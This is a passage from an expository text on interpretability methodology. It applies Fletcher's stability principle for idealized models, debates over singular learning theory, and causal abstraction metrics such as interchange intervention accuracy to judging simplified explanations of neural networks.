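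Two similar principles in the philosophy of physics concern what exists. John Earman (2004) holds that an effect in a model is not a genuine physical effect if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Jeremy Butterfield (2011) holds that if striking behaviour in an idealized limit is genuine, a weaker but still recognizable version occurs before the limit, and this weaker version is the real one. When a fluid boils, for example, a perfectly sudden jump in its density mathematically requires infinitely many particles. A kettle holds a finite number, so Earman would not count the perfect jump as real, and Butterfield would count the very steep change that remains as real.

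Suppose a circuit predicts some effect only as long as the heads outside it stay fixed at their average output. Earman's principle implies that the effect doesn't occur in the network. Fletcher's implies only that the circuit gives no reason to expect the effect, though another model might. Fletcher's conclusion is safer for a network, because the effect may well have a cause that the circuit leaves out. He also objects that the other two principles treat a model as either idealized or not, when idealization comes in degrees. Researchers can replace a false assumption with a slightly less false one and see how the prediction changes, which is the idea behind de-idealization.

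### Which models count as similar

"Sufficiently similar" is vague, and Fletcher makes it precise with a concept from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness without necessarily measuring distance. Let $X$ be a class of models and $x$ the one in use. A neighbourhood of $x$ is a set of models, always including $x$ itself, that count as similar to $x$ in some respect and to some degree. If $N(x)$ is the collection of all its neighbourhoods, a property $P$ is stable at $x$ when

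$$\text{there is a } U \in N(x) \text{ such that } P(y) \text{ holds for every } y \in U .$$

If similarity is measured by a distance, this means that $P$ holds for every model within some positive distance $r$ of $x$. Any positive $r$ satisfies the definition, however small. The precise principle is then that an inference is justified only if the property is stable in an appropriate topology on an appropriate class of models.

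Whether a prediction counts as stable can depend on which measure of similarity is considered appropriate, as Hadamard's own work shows. He later helped define a well-posed problem as one that has a unique solution, which changes only slightly when the data change slightly. The problem of his sliding particle meets these conditions, even though Duhem used it as the model case of instability. Fletcher explains that the two men compared paths differently. Hadamard counted two paths as similar if they stayed close up to some finite time, however late, while Duhem asked whether they stayed close for all future time.

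Two falling objects show the difference more simply. If they start $\delta_x$ apart and their speeds differ by $\delta_v$, they are $\delta_x + \delta_v t$ apart after time $t$. They will stay within a centimetre of each other for an hour if $\delta_x$ and $\delta_v$ are small enough, but they will eventually move further apart than that unless $\delta_v$ is exactly zero. A similar problem arises when a language model writes a long text, because it reads each token it has produced before choosing the next. A prediction about the next token may be stable while a prediction about the thousandth is not, since one different word early on can change everything after it.

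### Three choices for a neural network

Fletcher's principle covers any idealized model, whatever the source of its inaccuracy. Researchers can read every parameter of a neural network exactly, so the inaccuracy in interpretability comes from simplifying the network rather than from measurement error, as in Duhem's problem. Fletcher doesn't discuss neural networks, so applying his principle to them goes beyond his paper. To apply it, researchers have to choose a class of alternative models, a measure of similarity, and a tolerance on the prediction.

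A small example shows what each choice does. Suppose a unit in a network responds to two features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its true output is

$$3a + 2b + c\,ab ,$$

where $c$ is the strength of an interaction that occurs only when both features are present. A researcher simplifies this by setting $c = 0$, so that the effects just add up.

| $a$ | $b$ | Simplified model | Actual unit |
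|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | $5 + c$ |

The simplified model implies that the output exceeds 4 exactly when both features are present. This is true of the actual unit for every $c$ above −1, so the prediction is stable, and the researcher can use it knowing only that $c$ isn't strongly negative. The model also implies that the output never exceeds 5, which is false for every $c$ above 0, however small. This second prediction is unfit to use, even though it follows from the same false assumption as validly as the first.

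Whether the second prediction is stable depends on the class of alternatives. If the researcher has independent evidence that the two features can only suppress each other, then $c$ can't be positive, and "never exceeds 5" holds for every remaining alternative. Loosening the tolerance can also make the prediction stable, since "never exceeds 5 by more than 0.1" holds for any $c$ up to 0.1.

How far a good fit justifies trusting a prediction depends on the measure of similarity. Suppose each feature is present in a tenth of inputs, independently of the other, so that both occur together in one input in a hundred. If $c$ is −1.5, the additive model accounts for about 98% of the variance in the unit's output. Yet the output with both features present is 3.5, so the first prediction is stable but fails on exactly the inputs it was about. A measure based on the largest error would have shown a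 gap of 1.5.

In a real network, the class of alternatives is the hardest of the three things to choose. For example, the simplified circuit without backup heads wrongly predicts that removing the three name movers would nearly eliminate the network's preference for the right name. This prediction passes a stability test if the alternatives differ only slightly in how strongly each name mover acts, because they all make the same prediction. That class leaves out models with backup heads, which behave almost identically on ordinary sentences. If the researcher includes them and measures similarity by output on ordinary sentences, the test correctly finds the prediction unstable. If the researcher also compared the models under interventions, that would distinguish those with backup heads from those without.

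### The margin rule

Many predictions about networks concern which of several options will get the highest score, such as which token will have the highest logit. For these there is a simple way to calculate how much error a prediction can survive. Let $s_i$ be the score that the simplified model gives option $i$, and $t_i$ the network's actual score. The simplified model predicts that option $k$ will win, with margin

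$$m = s_k - \max_{j \neq k} s_j .$$

Suppose that no score is wrong by more than $\delta$. In the worst case, the winner's true score is lower than predicted by $\delta$ and a rival's is higher by $\delta$. For every rival $j$, then,

$$t_k - t_j \;\ge\; (s_k - \delta) - (s_j + \delta) \;\ge\; m - 2\delta ,$$

which is positive whenever $\delta < m/2$. The predicted top choice therefore survives if every score's error is below half the margin. Without further information nobody can improve on this limit, since errors of exactly half the margin can already produce a tie.

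Any positive margin makes the prediction stable in the formal sense, because some small amount of error is harmless. The rule specifies how much error is harmless, but it can be too strict, because an error that raises all the scores equally doesn't change the prediction. If researchers can directly measure the error in the difference between two scores, that error only has to be smaller than the gap between them.

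The circuit for indirect object identification has an average margin of 3.10 between the two names, 0.46 less than the full network's. The rule applies to each sentence separately, so these averages can't show that it holds, even though 0.46 is much smaller than 3.10. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, and some sentences may have a margin close to zero. The figures also compare only two names, so they don't rule out a higher score for some other word. In the worst case Wang and colleagues found, removing heads left the circuit and the network 3.09 apart. A prediction of which name scores higher after that removal would be safe only if the damaged circuit's margin were still more than 3.09.

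Errors often arise in the activations rather than the scores. The network's last step scores each token $i$ by multiplying the final activations by a fixed vector $u_i$, so an error $e$ in those activations changes the gap between the scores of tokens $k$ and $j$ by at most $\lVert u_k - u_j\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert$. Earlier errors pass through more layers, which may shrink or magnify them. Gupta and colleagues showed this when their equal steps around the ring of weekdays had uneven effects. The size of an activation error is therefore not enough to determine whether it changes the prediction.

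### Singular learning theory

A dispute over singular learning theory shows how a mathematically correct prediction can be unstable. The theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, applies to models in which many parameter settings can compute the same function. It describes an idealized learner that weighs all possible settings by Bayes' rule. This learner favours large regions of parameters with low loss, a measure of how badly the network does its task. The theory's central number, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, describes how fast these regions shrink as the loss limit falls. The volume of parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. Around an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$.

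The exponent is smaller if the lowest loss occurs along a whole curve or surface. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with two parameters in which the loss is zero along both axes, as it is for $x^2y^2$. The area with loss below $\varepsilon$ is of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the exponent is 1/2, whereas a simple count of parameters would give 1.

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that this kind of result depends on the loss having exactly the assumed shape. Among all possible loss functions, those with such a singularity form a set of measure zero, which means that a small random change almost certainly destroys it. The two-parameter example shows how. Add a tiny bowl, so that the loss is

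$$x^2y^2 + \eta\,(x^2 + y^2) ,$$

with $\eta$ a very small positive number. The lowest loss now occurs at a single point. When $\varepsilon$ is far below $\eta^2$, the area is about $\pi\varepsilon/\eta$, and the exponent has jumped from 1/2 to 1. No $\eta$ is small enough to prevent this, just as no positive $c$ is small enough to keep the unit's output from exceeding 5. Real networks supply such small discrepancies whenever they only approximate the function that a neat theory says they compute.

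Vaintrob gives a more realistic case. Researchers sometimes approximate a large matrix of a network's weights by the product of two thinner ones. The large matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions. In trained networks, most of them decline gradually, roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$ for the $i$-th value, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. To get a prediction from singular learning theory, one can set all the values below some cut-off to zero. An exact formula exists for comparison, and Vaintrob reports that the prediction is wrong even about how the result generally depends on the amount of data. The small values are not close enough to zero, and no clear gap separates them from the large ones. He leaves out much of the mathematics, so this is evidence of a serious problem but not yet a proof others can check.

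*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) drops the assumption that the network can represent the truth perfectly, though it keeps a weaker technical one. This partly answers the objection, since the theorem still holds for the true loss, whatever its shape. But the true loss may not have the same singularity as the simplified one.

Researchers who develop the theory also reply that experiments have to decide whether a formula for infinite data is useful with finite data. They point to encouraging results from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), which studied a small network that squeezes six features into two dimensions. In one solution, five of the feature directions form a pentagon and the sixth feature is left out. This has a loss of 0.0687 and a $\lambda$ of 7. In another, all six form a hexagon, which lowers the loss to 0.0482 but raises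 $\lambda$ to 8.5. With $n$ training examples and loss $L$, the theory prefers the solution with the smaller value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n .$$

If we ignore smaller terms, the pentagon wins up to about 450 examples and the hexagon wins above that. At 1,000 examples the hexagon is ahead by about 10, so by the margin rule each total could be off by almost 5 without changing the winner. The winner can therefore be stable even when the exact value of $\lambda$ is not. However, the network has only 18 parameters, and Vaintrob accepts in a later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, that the theory can work for models of about that size.

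That post separately challenges the assumption of infinite data. Vaintrob considers a network with 256 parameters that has to output zero for every input, a task for which the singularity is exact. He breaks the network's possible errors into components, which shrink so quickly that a realistic amount of data reveals only the first few. The measured coefficient therefore keeps rising with more data and would approach its limiting value only with an astronomical amount. A commenter on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* pointed out that Vaintrob's limiting value of 64 was much too high. Vaintrob agreed, adding that Watanabe had written to him about the same mistake, but maintained that the limit was still out of reach. The commenter was inclined to agree, without having done the calculation, but noted that the limiting value doesn't grow with width in a two-layer linear network,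 so the argument doesn't apply to every architecture.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a possible repair, which is to measure the coefficient at a chosen level of loss instead of letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero. In the two-parameter example, the tiny bowl hardly matters as long as $\varepsilon$ is far above $\eta$, and the area behaves as if the singularity were exact. The resulting number depends on the level chosen and not on the network alone, but it is stable under small errors. Vaintrob also values measurements of this kind, but disputes that singularities explain them in realistic networks. *Math for AI safety* lists as a further open question whether the theory's account of an idealized Bayesian learner predicts what ordinary training will find.

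### Can researchers choose their way to stability?

Whether a prediction counts as stable depends on the class of models and the measure of similarity, so a researcher could choose a class and measure that make a favourite prediction pass. In the extreme case, each model counts as similar only to itself, so every property is stable and the principle rules out no predictions.

Fletcher accepts that stability is always relative to these choices, but denies that researchers are free to make them as they like. His reason comes from his argument for the principle, which has three premises. First, people who use models to reason about the world may infer only what follows from the adequate ones, so if several models represent a thing equally well, a conclusion about it must follow from all of them. Second, models count as similar when the things they represent are similar in the ways that matter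 to the investigation. Third, representation is never exact, so a justified conclusion must also hold for things sufficiently similar to the one studied. By the third premise, the predicted property must hold for a range of similar things. By the second, similar models represent those things. Any of these models could have represented the original thing equally well, so by the first premise the prediction must follow from all of them.

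The second premise does most to answer the objection, because it ties similarity to what researchers can distinguish and care about. Fletcher does allow the extreme measure in some cases. If untreated rabbits have litters of six and treated ones have litters of ten, nobody confuses the two numbers, so each can be treated as similar only to itself. Researchers can also observe the winning token exactly. But the scores that a simplified model predicts are not exact, and researchers who know the model is false can't treat it as similar only to itself, because that would mean claiming it has no error.

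It is harder to tell when narrowing the class of models is legitimate. Geophysicists infer the density of the Earth's interior from earthquake waves, and very different densities can fit nearly the same data. They therefore exclude densities that vary implausibly over short distances, a technique called regularization, so that small changes in the data no longer change the answer much. Fletcher considers this an example of the principle, since scientists add assumptions to draw stable conclusions. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder has a similar role, since many different sets of directions could reconstruct the same activations.

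Geophysicists have better support for their added assumption, because they have some idea of which densities are reasonable, and implausible solutions also predict badly. Researchers who study neural networks have less independent evidence that a network's features are as sparse as the penalty makes them. Stability across sparse solutions therefore justifies trusting a prediction only to the extent that there are good reasons to exclude other solutions. This answer to the objection is only partial, because it rules out the most blatant choices but still allows convenient ones. Researchers can make convenient choices harder by fixing the class of solutions and the measure before they know the result, and by reporting the smallest change that breaks a prediction instead of only calling it stable.

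The principle may also be too demanding. It requires the prediction to hold in every model in the neighbourhood, and among models with millions of parameters there may nearly always be some contrived exception. Fletcher suggests that one might permit exceptions of probability zero. He leaves open whether to permit more, which he thinks may depend on how much risk the user can accept. Someone who needs assurance can't easily dismiss even a rare exception, because training might have produced that exact model.

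### Stable predictions that are false

A stable prediction can still be false, as the unit with $c = -1.5$ showed. Fletcher's principle allows for this because it gives only a necessary condition. It requires that some neighbourhood exists, but the network may lie outside it. Duhem's demand is stronger in its ideal form, because the physicist must also know how far off the premises may be and how much the conclusion then changes. For a simplified model of a network, this means comparing the model's actual error with the largest error under which the prediction still holds.

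When a stable prediction fails, the failure helps narrow down what is wrong with the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* sets out Duhem's better-known thesis that when an experiment contradicts a prediction, it shows that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is wrong, but not which one. If the prediction was unstable, the cause may be an error too small to matter for anything else. If the prediction would have survived any error in the chosen class up to a known size, the model has either a larger error or one outside that class, though the researcher still doesn't know which assumption is wrong.

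## Measuring how far the model's predictions miss

A stable prediction is safe only if the simplified model's error is within the range where the prediction still holds, so researchers have to measure that error. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs isn't enough when the prediction is about changes to the network's internals, as the example of the circuit without backup heads showed. The theory of causal abstraction describes how to compare a simplified model with a network while intervening on both in the same way.

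### Matching states and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a small network that compares shapes. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm for this task uses two intermediate variables, $Y_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $Y_2$ for whether the second does, and outputs "true" if they are equal.

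To test whether the network works this way, a researcher first maps its internal states to the algorithm's variables by choosing a part of the network for each variable and a rule that translates the activations there into the variable's value. In the example, four neurons hold $Y_1$ and four others in the same layer hold $Y_2$. The researcher then maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Copying new activations into the first four neurons corresponds to setting $Y_1$ to the value those activations represent. Finally, the researcher carries out both interventions and compares the outcomes.

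The usual intervention is an interchange, or swap. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies some of its activations into a run on another input, the base. Suppose the base is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". The source is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles, so its second pair matches. If we copy the source's value of $Y_2$ into the algorithm's run on the base, both variables are true and the output changes to "true". If the second group of neurons holds $Y_2$, copying their activations should change the network's output in the same way. The advantage of using activations from a real input, rather than random numbers, is that the researcher knows what they ought to mean.

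Let $L_i$ be the values of all the network's variables after intervention $i$, and $H_j$ the values of the algorithm's variables after intervention $j$. If $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates interventions, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network when

$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 possible inputs, and so 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of the two variables. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that the equation would hold in every case.

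Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of activation space after which a few of the new coordinates hold each variable. Training adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because training chooses the rotation by how well it scores, researchers have to compute the final score on swaps they didn't use in training.

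### From an exact match to a score

Hardly any simplified model of a trained network passes the exact test. The most common graded measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simplified model give the same output. For $n$ swaps $i_1, \dots, i_n$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{output of } H_{\omega(i_k)} = \text{output of } L_{i_k}\,\big],$$

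where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to how often the two agree on ordinary inputs.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, define a more general measure, the causal abstraction error. It averages a discrepancy $D$ over randomly drawn inputs and interventions:

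$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\,D\big(H_{\omega(i)}(Y),\; \tau_Y(L_i)\big)\big].$$

Here $Y$ is the set of variables in the simplified model that the researcher wants to compare, and $\tau_Y(L_i)$ gives the network's corresponding values. The error can penalize small mismatches less than large ones, and it can include intermediate variables as well as the output. The error equals 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy if $D$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, $Y$ contains only the output, and all the interventions are swaps.

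An example with invented figures shows how to read such a score. Suppose a researcher tests an algorithm on 200 random swaps and the network's output matches in 174 of them. The accuracy is 87%. By the usual formula for a proportion, the 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

either way, or about 5 points, so it runs from 82% to 92%.

If the researcher drew more swaps in the same way from the same kinds of input, the algorithm would probably predict between 82% and 92% of them correctly. The score doesn't justify 87% confidence in each prediction, because the 26 failures may have something in common. For example, if 20 of the swaps involved one kind of input and the algorithm got all 20 wrong, it was right in 174 of the other 180 cases, or 97%. For the same reason, the researcher can't use an average error in the margin rule. The score also doesn't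 measure how well the algorithm predicts the effects of other interventions, such as removing the neurons altogether.

The interval of 5 points assumes that the researcher decided on 200 swaps in advance. In practice, researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often one looks. The simplest kind relies only on each result lying between 0 and 1. For a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, it allows an error of

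$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

either way, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true value. With 200 swaps and a 5% risk, this gives about 10 points. The version that permits constant checking spreads the 5% over all possible stopping times, and after 200 swaps it gives about 19 points. The invented score of 87% would then be compatible with a true accuracy below 70%.

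A confidence interval based on betting is much narrower than the simple one when the results vary little. A hypothetical gambler bets against a proposed value of the true score, at odds that are fair if that value is right. If it is right, the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying the starting money by twenty. A value is ruled out at the 5% level if the gambler does this when betting against it. In one of Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 64 tests to establish an accuracy of at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,141.

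Asiaee also allows researchers to search for failures by testing suspicious cases more often. A plain average of the results would then make the simplified model look worse than it is on the original mixture of cases. To correct for this, the method weights each result by the probability of choosing that intervention under the original plan, divided by its probability during the search. Searching this way finds failures sooner, but it can slow the confirmation of a good score. In the experiment just mentioned, it raised the number of tests from 64 to 131.

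### The interventions fix the claim

Even a narrow interval surrounds an average that the researcher defined. Geiger and colleagues list three choices behind any such number: how to measure the similarity of two states, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarize the results. They think the right choices depend on the use. For safety, one might demand a perfect match on some inputs and accept a much looser match on others.

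Asiaee's experiments show how much the second choice matters. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognize handwritten digits, then built simplified versions that kept only 256 units of the second layer. One version kept the units whose activations varied most, one merged units using fitted linear formulas, and one kept units at random. He then swapped units' values between images, including each unit with a fixed probability, and checked whether the simplified version and the original still predicted the same digit.

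| Simplified version | Agreement at swap probability 0.1 | Agreement at swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most variable units | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merged units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

At a probability of 0.1, about 26 of the 256 units change in each test, and at 0.5 about 128 do. A researcher who reported only the 0.1 column could truthfully claim over 95% agreement for half a layer chosen at random, but no version came close to 90% in the 0.5 column. The 0.1 column supports predictions about small disturbances, and the 0.5 column shows that those predictions don't extend to large ones.

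The scoring method also matters, mostly under severe interventions. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, Asiaee found no detectable difference between counting wrong digits and comparing the full lists of probabilities. At 0.5, counting wrong digits gave a score of 67% and comparing probabilities gave 58%, with intervals that didn't overlap. He recommends reporting results for several intervention strengths instead of one.

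An average can also hide a large error on a particular intervention. Sander Beckers and colleagues proposed using the largest discrepancy over all interventions, which is safer for someone who needs assurance but much harder to estimate. The two measures differ greatly for the indirect object identification circuit, which matches the network well on average but not after the removal of heads that produces the largest discrepancy.

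Asiaee tested parts of that circuit with another kind of intervention. He ran GPT-2 small on altered sentences, copied in the activations of selected heads from the original sentences, and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored. Copying in three name-mover heads recovered 96.4% of it, and copying in a set of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The other heads may still matter, because the name movers act near the end of the computation and their original activations probably already contain the results of the earlier heads' work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that restoring these three heads restores the behaviour, but not that they can work out the answer on their own.

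### What lies behind a partial score

An accuracy of 70% could mean that a simplified model is exactly right for most inputs or somewhat wrong for all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried to separate these cases. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly, and tested several accounts of its intermediate steps, such as adding the first two numbers before the third or adding the last two first. Up to layer 4 the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had the complete sum. In between, every account that named an intermediate step was only partly accurate.

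Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different accounts apply to different inputs. For each account and each pair of the 1,000 possible inputs, they recorded whether swaps between the two inputs gave the predicted results. A search then assigned each account as many inputs as possible while keeping its accuracy above a chosen threshold. Any remaining inputs went to a trivial account, in which the network simply outputs the sum. This account is always right but doesn't explain how the network computes the sum, so they report coverage as well as accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs assigned to an account that includes an intermediate step.

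Accuracy and coverage trade off against each other. In a second task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". When the researchers required perfect accuracy, single accounts covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations of accounts covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, single accounts covered all the inputs, so combining them added nothing. An account could therefore score 80% over all the inputs while being exactly right for no more than half of them.

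The search behind the combined models sorts inputs by their results, so it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which account applies to an untested input. Researchers could test every input in these two tasks, but they can't do that with ordinary text. The accuracy also counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same account, so the claim is narrower than it would be if all swaps counted.

Another limitation of interchange intervention accuracy is that it compares only final outputs, so an algorithm can get the output right after a swap even if its intermediate steps differ from the network's. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four conditions that also cover the intermediate steps. The paper divides the network and the simplified model into the same number of steps. Its conditions need a function $\alpha$ that translates activations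 into the simplified model's symbols and a function $\gamma$ that translates symbols back into activations.

Two of the conditions compare internal states. In the first, the researcher runs the network and the simplified model from the input up to a given step and checks that the network's translated activations equal the model's symbols. In the second, the model starts from the network's state just before that step, so the comparison tests only that step. The other two conditions check the network's final output. The researcher replaces either everything up to the step or only the step with the simplified model's version, translates the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. Each condition must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

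Errors can accumulate across steps, so testing each step on its own isn't enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and on different inputs each time, the whole chain may be wrong on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues found that the study behind a well-known account of how a small network does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) had tested individual components but not the accumulated error.

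They also applied the conditions to a two-layer network that determines whether a set of logical requirements can all be met at once. Each problem had ten requirements of the form "this or that", with up to five variables. The network was right 99.76% of the time. According to their account, it first reads the requirements and then checks the possible assignments of true and false to the variables. Five variables allow only 32 assignments. They report that both this account and the one for modular addition satisfy the four conditions, which they describe as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Someone has to design a separate $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for each account.

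### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers don't know the true explanation of a large network, so they can't easily tell whether a measure gives good scores to good explanations. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by using ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. The systems include a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, the 6502 processor from the 1970s, and a small network compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers wrote the correct description and made faulty ones by altering the system, the description or the translation between them. They then tested more than thirty measures.

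Neither measures of how well a description fits the observed outputs nor measures of what information the internal states contain reliably separated the correct descriptions from the faulty ones. Measures based on matching interventions did best, but not equally well. In six further experiments, each with a fault that ordinary observation would miss, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the faults. The causal abstraction error detected all six when the interventions also disturbed the parts of the system that the description leaves out, and four when they did not.

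A description implies that whatever it leaves out makes no difference to the behaviour it describes. Researchers can test this by overwriting the omitted parts with random values and checking whether the behaviour changes. In one of the six experiments, however, these disturbances also raised the error of the correct description, which made the faulty one harder to distinguish from it.

The same researchers designed the measure that did best and chose the faults used to test it, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than a perfect score on an independent test would be. The failures of interchange intervention accuracy are more informative, because a single clear failure shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a correct description.

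For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a faulty description, but rarer faults take more tests to find. If a description is wrong in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of missing the fault in $n$ random tests is $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of catching it takes roughly $3/p$ tests. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this relationship by compiling networks that rank the numbers in a list and testing a description that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. The number of tests needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, because inputs that exposed the error became rarer, and it hardly depended on the network's internal complexity.

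Even if the invented algorithm had matched the network in all 200 swaps instead of 174, the test would still have had an 82% chance of missing a fault that appears once in a thousand swaps. Someone who wants to rule out a rare harmful behaviour would need thousands of random tests, or a good idea of where to look.

### Wrong models that score well

More tests don't help if none of them can reveal the fault. Imagine a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that copies $x_1$ to an internal variable and then to its output, and ignores $x_2$. In all the data, the inputs are either both 0 or both 1. A researcher proposes a simplified model in which $x_2$ determines the internal variable, which determines the output. The model predicts every output correctly, even when the researcher sets the internal variable by hand. By the definition of causal abstraction, it is a perfect match on these inputs,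 although it has the wrong input as the cause. Its predictions can fail once the inputs differ. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, the model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

The same thing could easily happen in practice. If every test sentence for indirect object identification named the indirect object first, as the one about Mary and John does, a model in which the network copies the first name would match the network's output as well as one in which it copies the name that occurs only once.

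One remedy is to attach the condition "$x_1 = x_2$" to the simplified model. Its predictions are then correct within their stated range, which may be enough for forecasting outputs, but the model is still wrong about the cause. The other remedy is to change one input and not the other. The test of omitted parts that Méloux and colleagues recommend would overwrite $x_1$, which the faulty model leaves out, with random values, and the output would change. This works only if the researcher is willing to put the network in states that never occur in the data.

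The translation between the network and the simplified model creates a more general problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation may be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that copy values from other inputs. Their assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart and must have, for each possible output, some state that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

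Roughly, this is because an unrestricted translation can itself compute what the algorithm computes. Each input produces distinct activations, so the translation can in effect identify which inputs went into a swap. It can then choose a state that makes the rest of the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The resulting perfect match comes from the translation, and a different algorithm would have matched just as well.

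The theorem shows that such a translation exists, but not that it can be found from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible, non-linear translations and tested them on swaps held out from training. On the task with two pairs, using lists of numbers instead of shapes, the translations were over 80% accurate for a small network whose weights were still random. The researchers also tried language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable for the order of the names. Accuracy was 100% for networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most flexible translation fitted the largest network almost perfectly from the start of training, although that network began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

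Translations limited to rotations gave more sensible results. Their accuracy on the largest language model rose as the network learned the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But this restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly, which is itself an idealization and sometimes false. On the task with two pairs, the rotations scored poorly in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer held the variables there, yet flexible translations scored almost perfectly in the same layer. Nobody can tell from these scores alone whether the rotations failed to find variables that were there or the flexible translations produced the match themselves. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

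Flexible translations didn't succeed everywhere. For an algorithm that stores the first item, their scores stayed near 50%, probably because the translations weren't powerful enough. So a high score with a modest translation is still somewhat informative, though it's hard to say how much. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, and treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues reply, in effect, that the test shows nothing unless someone limits the translation.

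Their suggested remedies come from earlier work on probes, where the same trade-off arose. Researchers can test how well a translation fits arbitrary targets, to see how much it can memorize. They can also plot accuracy against the translation's complexity instead of reporting one number, or prefer the translation that takes the least information to describe. None of these remedies settled the debate about probes. Méloux and colleagues instead restrict the translation by assigning each part of the network to at most one variable, but concede that this only reduces the problem.

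*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a check that works for any method. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested so many regions that some appeared to respond by chance. The paper reports a similar result for a randomly weighted version of the language network BERT. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

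Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. Other false findings survive because their effects are large compared with chance, though not compared with what the same method finds in a random network. The paper therefore recommends rerunning the whole analysis on explicit alternatives to the trained network. A version with random weights shows how much of the score is due to the architecture and the method. Randomizing a single block of layers, or using a copy saved partway through training, tests narrower claims about where and when the network acquired a mechanism.

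Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights could change the meaning of the invented 87% score. If the same procedure scored 80% on 200 swaps in the random network, the trained network would be ahead by 7 points. The 95% interval for that difference extends about 7 points either way and just includes zero, so the researcher would have little evidence that the algorithm describes anything the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still calls this comparison a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all pass it.

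## Changing the inputs

An explanation that passes all these checks has passed them only on inputs the researchers chose. People usually want to rely on it for other inputs, so the next step is to change the inputs and see whether the simplified model still predicts the network's behavior.

The mildest test uses new samples from the same source, such as new sentences from the templates used to find a circuit. A harder test uses inputs of a new kind, such as longer sentences or another language. The most demanding test is to search for the worst case within a fixed distance of a given input, such as one replaced word or a slight change to every pixel of an image.

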